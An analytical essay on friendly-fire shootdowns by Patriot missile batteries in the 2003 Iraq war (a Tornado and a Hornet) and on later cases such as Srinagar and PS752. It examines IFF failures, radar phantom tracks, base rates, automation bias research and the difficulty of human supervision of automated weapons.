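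The fault in the Tornado's IFF was hard to catch. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the system off, deliberately or by accident. Crews had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

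These findings cleared the dead Tornado crew of blame. Riggs reports that another Patriot battery first heard that the crew were at fault, and press accounts claimed that they had failed to switch on their IFF. Government Executive repeated a report that the jet had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. The board found that the jet had followed the published speeds and heights.

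Of the eight factors, the board was most definite about Mode 4, finding that a reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. It found only that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. Even that may overstate their effect, because if the whole IFF set had lost power, the Tornado couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either, and loading the codes would have made no difference.

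Better communications might have helped even if a jet's transponder wasn't working. The board thought that a crew with a wider view of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friend whose IFF wasn't working. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. It argues that a Patriot crew who knew that two jets were coming home together would have been more likely to override the computer.

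US Central Command, which ran the war, released its findings on 14 May 2004, the same day as the British summary. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. Nobody was charged or disciplined.

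Both inquiries found that the transponder failed and that the crew followed the rules, but five of the eight factors in the British inquiry concern the Patriot battery or the way the Army used it. The British account explains the accident better, because transponders fail on many flights without the aircraft being taken for a missile. The Tornado's failure became a reason to shoot only because the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were loose enough to fit a landing jet. In an MIT thesis, McCarthy analysed the accident with a method developed by Leveson, who also studied the Black Hawk shootdown. He looked for problems in how the parts of the system worked together, as well as for parts that broke.

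The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, wanted every aircraft to check its IFF after take-off by exchanging a query and reply with a control authority. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

### What a short delay might have changed

The board said that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

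A track's classification depends on its movement so far, and a few seconds of movement can fit more than one kind of object. A jet starting its descent towards a radar and a missile diving at that radar may look alike at first, but the missile has to keep heading for the radar, while the pilot has to slow down, level off and line up with a runway. At 400 knots, a jet covers about 12 kilometres in a minute, which is far enough for the difference to show.

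On this view, the crew only needed to wait, even if they noticed nothing wrong. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile was real, because an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. The board estimated that they had about a minute to decide. It did not say how long a delay would have been enough, so it is unclear whether they could have waited that long and still defended themselves against a real missile.

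The article in The Cove gives a longer timeline, with three minutes between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction. It also repeats the board's one-minute figure, so its author evidently saw no conflict. The three minutes could include a repeated IFF query, the decision and the missile's flight. However, the article cites no source for the three minutes, and they are hard to reconcile with the British summary, because the Tornado first met the criteria as it began its descent and was hit just after that.

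If the three-minute figure is right, the crew had more time to check with someone else. But the wrong label also lasted for up to three minutes, so a brief pause might not have been enough to correct it.

Accounts also disagree about which type of missile was fired and what the Patriot screen showed. MIT Technology Review identifies the missile as a PAC-2, the older type of Patriot interceptor, which explodes near its target, while FlightGlobal identifies it as a PAC-3, a newer type that hits the target directly. Riggs's Army sources told him that the screen showed a cruise missile, but the British board and Hawley both say the false label was an anti-radiation missile.

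### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

A day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf, in southern Iraq. The pilot fired on the radar and destroyed its antenna, but didn't hurt the crew, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The Defense Science Board counted this as a third friendly-fire incident because the pilot believed he was attacking an enemy missile system.

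According to Government Executive, the crew may have left the Patriot to run automatically while they took cover, and its radar may have misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop the Patriot from firing. The HARM that reached the Patriot's radar from the American F-16 was an anti-radiation missile, the same type of threat that the Tornado's battery thought it was facing.

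Allied aircrews were already nervous about the Patriot batteries, and some had dropped chaff, made violent turns or called AWACS controllers to get a Patriot radar to stop tracking them. Riggs reports that shortly before a Patriot missile killed him, Lieutenant Nathan White, a Hornet pilot on the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, wrote to his mother about steering clear of the batteries.

### The launchers on standby

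After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. Patriot's automatic mode gave people few chances to step in, so batteries set their launchers to standby while keeping their computers in automatic mode, as Hawley describes. The computer could still detect and classify a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

In effect, commanders were using the automatic mode as a semi-automatic one. But an order to get ready now released the missile, so anyone who forgot which mode the computers were in could give that order without meaning to fire.

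Just after midnight on 2 April, White was flying one of two Hornets returning to the Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid near Karbala. The area lay on the invasion route to Baghdad, and intelligence officers had warned the Patriot battalion to expect heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, whose staff also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected it too, and its crew decided it was heading for them and the unit they were protecting. With each report, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

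Agreement like this is good evidence only if the radars' errors are independent. Suppose each radar shows a false missile on one night in a hundred. If the errors are unrelated, both will show one on the same night only once in 10,000 nights, and the operators would be right to take two reports seriously. If a single cause can produce false missiles on both radars at once, both could be wrong almost as often as one. The operators had less confirmation than they thought, because both batteries used the same kind of radar to watch the same sky, and one battery's report reached the command centre before the second battery made its own judgement.

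Riggs describes events inside the battalion, but he had left it before that night and relied on unnamed Army sources. According to them, Echo Battery's screen showed a track that several batteries were following, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. It didn't resemble any false track the crew had seen.

With seconds left, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. Two missiles left the battery and destroyed the Hornet.

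The Washington Post reports that, in Central Command's version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. Hawley's version is probably closer to the truth. His team read the boards' reports and interviewed knowledgeable personnel, and Riggs's sources also describe an order that "cocked the gun" and led to an automatic launch. Bringing the launchers to ready had the same effect as an order to fire, so a short public summary could easily have treated the two as the same.

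Echo's crew could have pressed a button to see the track's flight data, which would have shown whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that the missiles launched before anyone could check.

Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. On its screen, the second Hornet suddenly changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but the officers held their fire to study the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed that these 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

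If these accounts are accurate, the crews could sometimes tell that the system was wrong without needing better software. Alpha's officers had time to look, and Echo's had learned the day before that a convincing symbol could be misleading.

### Who was to blame for the Hornet

An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. It concluded that there was still enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley calls this conclusion hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

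The Army investigators also criticised that training. In classified reports that Hawley quotes, they complained of "rote drills" for a job that required judgement. They thought Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. It is hard to hold both views comfortably, because if the Army had drilled its officers to follow routines and trust the screen, it was asking a lot of this one to overrule the screen while a missile was in the air.

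Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Its findings took more than 20 months to appear, partly because its commander had asked for a review. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. But he told Riggs that the Army should have warned all pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

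### What the radars had detected

It is still unclear what the Patriot crews were tracking. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the Hornet for a missile, but its summary doesn't explain why a jet looked like something much faster. The Defense Science Board, and Hawley in 2007, also wrote that the system classified the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

In 2017, Hawley gave a different account. There was no ballistic missile, and the crews saw a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. The PAC-3 carries its own seeker, a small radar that guides it at the end of its flight. When the interceptor arrived, its seeker searched for a missile and found the Hornet instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

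These accounts could be compatible if two Patriot radars created a phantom missile from a real aircraft, a mechanism Postol proposes in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

A radar measures distance by timing. It sends out a pulse, waits for the reflection, and multiplies half the waiting time by the speed of light. If two similar radars are working in the same mode, an aircraft reflects pulses from both. One radar may pick up a reflection of its neighbour's pulse and treat it as a late reflection of its own. It then places a second object farther away than the aircraft. The error in distance is

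(*c* × *dt* + *dR*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the delay between the two radars' pulses, and *dR* is the extra distance that the neighbour's pulse travels.

In one of Postol's examples, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light can travel 15 kilometres out and back in that time, so the phantom appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. Because it lies along the same line of sight, it also appears higher. An aircraft 20 kilometres from the radar and 10 kilometres up would produce a phantom 35 kilometres away and 17.5 kilometres up. The phantom moves as the aircraft moves, but at a different speed and angle. Postol finds that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the phantom's height, speed and descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al Samoud.

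This would explain why some people describe a misidentified aircraft and others a false track. The reflections came from a real Hornet, but the object on the screen was somewhere else and moving differently. It would also make the interceptor's encounter with the Hornet less of a coincidence. A phantom lies beyond the aircraft that creates it, so an interceptor flying towards the phantom could pass close to the aircraft.

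The changed conditions also fit the theory. The Defense Science Board counted 62 Patriot batteries deployed by the United States and its allies. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to have so many working so close to one another and to other radars. Aircraft may also have been easier to mistake for Iraq's missiles, which the Board describes as relatively slow.

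Postol calls the theory an informed guess, and he had to estimate where the batteries were. He also sees a separate fault that the theory doesn't explain. An interceptor should search only a limited area near its expected target, but according to Postol, two of the missiles made large course corrections and locked on to aircraft whose paths were very different from those of the targets they had been fired at. Even if the radars created a phantom target, the seekers should perhaps have rejected the jets.

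The records that could settle the question may not exist. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working that night, and that soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down. The Defense Science Board acknowledges that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

### A category that was too broad and a missile that did not exist

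In the Tornado's case, Patriot was tracking a real object in the right place, but misidentified it because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Engineers could have reduced the danger by narrowing the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, although a battery might then have failed to recognise one that nobody knew about. But there were some 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged, so broad criteria were the worse choice.

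If Hawley's later account is right, narrower criteria would have done little to protect the Hornet. Patriot should shoot down an object falling towards a battery on the path of a ballistic missile. The track fitted that description, but the computer had built it out of misleading reflections and there was no such object. To catch the mistake, the crew would have needed a way to check whether the object existed, such as a sensor that didn't share the interference. If the earlier accounts are right and the system classified the Hornet itself as a missile, the error was more like the one that brought down the Tornado.

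IFF also worked differently in the two cases. A single Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado. In the Hornet case, the false missile on the screen had no transponder, and a crew expecting a ballistic missile would not expect a reply. The Hornet, 15 kilometres away, could have been answering every query correctly, and the false missile would still have been on the screen.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force guarded against both errors with a cruder rule, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

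## After 2003: base rates and the difficulty of supervising an automatic weapon

Barring Patriot from firing was tolerable in the last days of a war that Iraq was losing, but the Army still needed a missile defence for the next war. In August 2003 a task force of the Defense Science Board began studying what the war had shown about Patriot. It finished in June 2004. A short summary came out in January 2005, but the full report is secret.

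The task force called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements clearly worked, and the ninth probably did. The task force also found three shortfalls that contributed to the friendly fire.

Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as expected from training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. It wanted Mode 4 fixed. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, so that crews would have some way to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was silent.

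Awareness of the wider air picture was also poor. The task force found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, the AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships were "simply not there", although people tended to assume they were. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that was weak. The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case, because its communications equipment was still in transit.

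The last shortfall was the way the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war they encountered nine missiles, while their own side made some 41,000 flights. The task force wanted operators to have more control, and warned that this would require changing the software, displays and training together.

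### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Two of the 11 targets that American Patriot batteries engaged, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the same two losses come to one in 20,500, which makes Patriot look very reliable. That rate is useful to a pilot about to take off, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such a symbol turns out to be a friend.

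Bayes' rule connects them. Let *M* mean that an object is an enemy missile, *F* that it is a friendly flight, and *E* that a battery engages it. Then

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*E* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*E* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*)]

The left side is the chance that an object that Patriot engages is a missile. P(*E* | *M*) is the share of missiles that it engages, which in 2003 was nine out of nine. P(*E* | *F*) is the share of friendly flights that it engages, one in 20,500. P(*M*) and P(*F*) are the base rates, the shares of missiles and friendly flights among all the objects in the sky.

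The calculation is easier in odds. Before any engagement, the odds that a given object was a missile were 9 to 41,000, or about 1 to 4,556. Patriot was 20,500 times as likely to engage a missile as a friendly flight, so an engagement multiplies the odds by 20,500. That gives odds of 4.5 to 1, meaning that nine in 11 engagements were of missiles. With the same ratio of missiles to friendly flights, getting mistaken engagements down to one in a hundred would have required Patriot to mistake only one flight in about 450,000, an error rate 22 times lower than it had.

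If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all while making the same two errors, friendly aircraft would have accounted for two of 902 engagements, or about 0.2 percent. A crew in that war could have trusted the missile symbol almost without thinking, even though the software would have been no better and the same three airmen would have died.

Even nine in 11 overstates the reliability of the anti-radiation missile symbol that the Tornado's battery saw. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only thing that an American battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is far too few for a rate, but it shows why a crew needs a separate base rate for each label. The British board advised fitting the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, which in effect meant taking the base rate into account.

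The figure of one in 20,500 is also uncertain, because it rests on only two shootdowns. Even if every flight had run the same independent risk, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

The flights were not independent trials, because several radars could watch each one. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one shootdown for every 1.2 million. No battery saw every flight, so these figures are upper limits. The observations were not independent either, because two radars can make the same error, as they may have done with the Hornet. The risk also varied between flights. It must have been far greater than one in 20,500 for a jet with a dead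 transponder descending towards a battery, and close to zero for many others.

The number of shootdowns also understates how often false missiles appeared on Patriot screens. If the soldiers who spoke to Riggs were right, crews held their fire against 16 more false missiles. Adding the two shootdowns gives at least 18 false missile tracks, compared with nine real missiles that Patriot engaged. By that count, a crew that saw a missile symbol should have expected it to be false about two times in three. The death toll stayed at three partly because some crews didn't trust the symbols on their screens.

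### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, sent an email asking how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley, who told his director that the shootdowns hadn't surprised him. Hawley's 1992 paper had drawn on what psychologists already knew about people who supervise machines.

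The general had asked about vigilance, which people find very hard to maintain for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance of anyone monitoring an automatic system. Staying alert was especially hard in the Iraq war because, with up to 40 American batteries deployed and nine missiles to engage, most crews probably went the whole month without a real target. Automation also gives the operator more to watch, since a more complex system has more parts whose status can change. And a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless, so people stop doing it.

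When something goes wrong, a person who has only been watching notices late and takes longer to step in. In Vane's "minute of panic", the crew was scrambling to work out what was happening. Over time, operators who rarely do a job by hand also get worse at it, as airlines have found with pilots who rely too much on the autopilot. Simulators help, but Hawley points out that it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a person's judgement matters most.

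The Army saw automation as a way to reduce the skill its crews needed. Hawley argues that automation usually requires more skill, because people can sensibly overrule a computer only if they understand how it reaches its answers. Patriot crews instead trained on the rote drills that the Army's investigators later criticised, and the Army judged them ready once they could perform those drills. Like the software, a crew trained this way can handle the situations that somebody foresaw but not the others, which are the ones where the software needs help.

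Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. The crew has the authority to stop a launch but no basis for deciding when to use it. For about 20 years, American policy had required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience officials were satisfied if anyone at all was at the console.

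After the war, Hawley gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. He writes that a warrant officer on the investigating team later told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for this story, and he cautions that his field is very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting when or how many. The Army could have learned from the paper what to look for, but not that two aircraft would be lost.

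His own profession had not done much better. In 2007 Hawley reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot. The early ones dealt mainly with displays, controls and questionnaires, and the later ones were much the same, even though the operators' job had changed from working the system to supervising it. None of the assessments he found discussed whether crews could supervise it effectively. The Army usually classed crews' mistakes in tests as training problems to fix later, and it never fixed most of them.

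### What the Army changed

The Army did accept that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley thinks may be the most important change. It also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements. Training began to cover incidents like those of 2003, and instructors showed trainees how to query the system about its classification of a track.

The Army also tried to give the person who decides whether to fire a fuller picture of the situation. Until then, two people in a van had run a battery's engagements. A new Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post would bring more information together, much as the combat information centre does on an Aegis cruiser, and might take over the decision to fire. The Army tested the idea in 2006, along with new software meant to correct many of the faults that had shown up in Iraq.

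Hawley, whose team assessed the human side of that test, was alarmed before it began because the test unit was completing its training events without reaching the level of performance they were meant to produce. During the test, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's own evaluators concluded that operators needed more preparation for the new software than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless included little about these problems.

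Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. If a test exposes a fault in the equipment, the programme's manager has to plan a fix, and an evaluator follows it up. If a test exposes bad training, the evaluator can inform the commands in charge of training, but it judged that it had no authority to make them act. So a problem caused partly by the software and partly by the crew's training would tend to be only partly fixed.

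In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The old kinds of error still appeared in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

The Army also restricted the automatic mode. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army's later manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule protects aircraft that Patriot correctly identifies as aircraft, but it would not have applied to either 2003 shootdown. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the crews who killed the Hornet's pilot thought they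 were tracking a ballistic missile.

The Air Force's control over firing covers every kind of target, so it does not have that gap. In 2017 Hawley reported that the Air Force still held this authority for any Patriot launch. An officer outside the battery may see more of the air traffic and does not feel personally under attack, though the crew may still have no time to ask.

### The same automation in two services

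The Navy's Aegis can do nearly everything that Patriot can, but the Navy uses it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) compares the two to find out how much depends on the organisation and how much on the machine.

Patriot and Aegis can both identify tracks, pick out threats and fire without anyone's approval, though a person can still stop them. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and stresses in training that the equipment can fail.

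Aegis's design also lets crews separately switch on rules that query IFF within a chosen area, rules that assign identities, and rules that clear false tracks from the screen. Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, so its crews have far less choice and fewer ways to automate only the steps they trust.

People can also err by overriding a computer that is right, unlike with Patriot in 2003, when they accepted a wrong answer. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were under great stress, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year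 before.

The comparison shows that a person in the decision chain doesn't guarantee a good decision. It is weaker evidence that the two services' habits caused their accidents, because it rests on a few cases and the Army had a stronger reason to automate, since Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Navy training manual that the study quotes dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes's crew had learned three years earlier.

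The manual's advice is also less cautious than it first appears. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get friendly aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Because this is identification by elimination, a sailor can distrust the equipment, follow the manual and still shoot down a friend with a broken transponder. The Navy's approach also didn't prevent the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg from shooting down an American jet in 2024.

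### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may act on the machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

In 2007 Hawley described the Patriot crews' conduct as automation bias. A later Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted by Brookings, similarly found that the operator in the Hornet case approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If Hawley's later account of that night is right, automation bias fits less well, because the officer was mistaken about which mode the computers were in rather than too ready to trust their advice about whether to fire.

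Experimenters can do something like rerunning a shootdown with a different adviser, which investigators can't. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then showed one picture again without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong but didn't say that its opinions were random.

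When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect, and participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, that confidence averaged 66 out of 100 among people who kept their answer and 49 among those who changed it.

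These effects are large, but the participants may have been reasonable to change their answers. They were unsure of what they had seen, nobody told them how they were doing, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Switching would have been sensible if the robot really had been better. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't separate trust in machines from trust in any second opinion. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting.

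An experiment with future officers produced much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education. Those people came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

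Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received advice that was right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested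 adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent), and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. The level of testing made little difference to the public.

The cadets were harder to mislead, though it is not clear why. Their training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But they were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores only partly accounts for this. Another difference is that the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

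The other main result is that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure seems too high. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in roughly 44 percent of them, or about 520. The comparison covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all the rounds with advice, even those in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

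Better evidence of aversion comes from serving soldiers. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

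A crew could approve fewer strikes without getting better at catching the wrong ones, which is a limit that matters particularly for friendly fire. If the crew simply distrusted the computer, it could turn down good and bad recommendations alike and be no better at telling a jet from a missile. The effect of the added detail is also ambiguous, because an explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike helps only if the recommendation is right.

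Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students disagreed with recommendations about cyber threats more often when they believed an AI had made them. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied people searching for underwater threats, with and without software that marked likely targets. The software didn't improve their performance when they were alert. Tiredness made them more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for a crew on duty at about three in the morning, when the Tornado came in to land.

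The results of these experiments may differ largely because some participants could check an identification and others couldn't. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture, while the cadets could compare an aircraft's shape with a guide. A Patriot crew was in between, since it couldn't see the aircraft but could call up the track's flight data if it had time and thought to.

The Patriot crews' job was hard because the alarm came so rarely, and none of the experiments reproduces that. In the cadets' experiment, for instance, the advice was wrong about half the time and the median session took 12 minutes. A Patriot operator might watch for weeks before the first missile symbol that mattered. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy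 varies. If that holds for air defence, experiments with unreliable advisers will make supervision look easier than it is, and improving the software will make the remaining errors harder for a crew to catch.

### When there is no time to check

Having a person approve every launch can be too slow against a large attack. If 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs ten seconds to check each track, it can check only six. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against such saturation attacks, because operators who trust the system too little will restrict it so much that it fails. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with Patriot facing aircraft and missiles at the same time.

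Even in Iraq, trusting the screen could lead to fewer deaths on average than holding fire. Nine of the 11 engagements on record were against real missiles. At that rate, a crew with no time to learn anything more has two chances in 11 of killing the two people in a jet if it fires, an average of 0.36 deaths. If it holds fire, there are nine chances in 11 that a real missile lands, so firing leads to fewer deaths on average if the missile would kill even one person. If two symbols in three were false, as the soldiers' accounts suggest, the missile would have to kill more than four people for the same to be true. Intelligence officers had warned the battalion that shot down the Hornet about chemical warheads, so its officers had reason to fear many more deaths than that.

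Checking a track's speed takes a few seconds and can greatly change the odds, so the value of a human supervisor depends heavily on how much time there is. In the Tornado case, that time is disputed. The British board thought the battery crew had about a minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that it had less than ten seconds. A minute is long enough to call up the flight data and perhaps ask another battery, but in ten seconds a crew can do little more than accept or reject the computer's answer.

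According to Brookings, Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, argues that forces should gain time by accepting more danger to their machines, letting an unmanned system wait or move closer for a better look instead of firing quickly in self-defence. This works when only the machine is at risk. A Patriot battery has soldiers in it and often a city or an army behind it, so waiting puts people in danger.

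Commanders could instead change the mode as conditions change, allowing automatic fire under heavy attack and requiring human approval when nearly everything overhead is friendly. The base rates support this, but someone has to notice when conditions have changed. In Iraq, the Army kept its crews ready for a barrage that never came. The opposite mistake is just as possible. Commanders could still be requiring human approval when a saturation attack begins, because nearly everything overhead had been friendly until then.

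## 2019 to 2026: shootdowns in which people made the decision to fire

In each of the three investigated shootdowns between 2019 and 2024, a person decided to fire, rather than an automatic mode. Crews at an Indian air base, in an Iranian missile unit and on an American cruiser mistakenly hit one aircraft each. All three crews lacked information that would have shown the aircraft to be harmless.

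### A helicopter returning to Srinagar

On the morning of 27 February 2019, a day after Indian jets bombed a site inside Pakistan, Pakistani aircraft attacked across the line that divides Kashmir. While fighters from both sides were in the air, an Indian Air Force Mi-17 helicopter was heading back to its base at Srinagar. The base's own air defences fired an Israeli-made SPYDER missile at it. The helicopter crashed at Budgam, killing the six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground.

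In October 2019 the new head of the air force, Air Chief Marshal R. K. S. Bhadauria, said a court of inquiry had confirmed that an Indian missile hit the helicopter. He called it a big mistake and announced action against two officers. In 2023 a court martial recommended dismissing the group captain who had been the base's chief operations officer. According to Indian newspapers, the inquiry found that the helicopter's IFF was off and that ground staff and aircrew had communicated badly.

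A slow, low-flying contact approaching Srinagar is usually a friendly aircraft returning, but during an attack it could be hostile. With the helicopter's transponder off, the missile crew couldn't use IFF to tell which it was. Somebody could have known why there was no IFF response, unlike in 2003, when the Tornado's IFF fault was hidden. The base could also have recognised the helicopter without IFF, because it was one of the base's own flights. The official statements attribute the shootdown to people and procedures, and don't mention any automatic classification by the missile system.

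### An airliner on a rotated screen

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people aboard. The missile crew had the same problem as in friendly-fire cases, telling an attacker from everything else in the sky, although the airliner was neutral rather than friendly. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were expecting retaliation, and the authorities had not closed the airspace to airliners.

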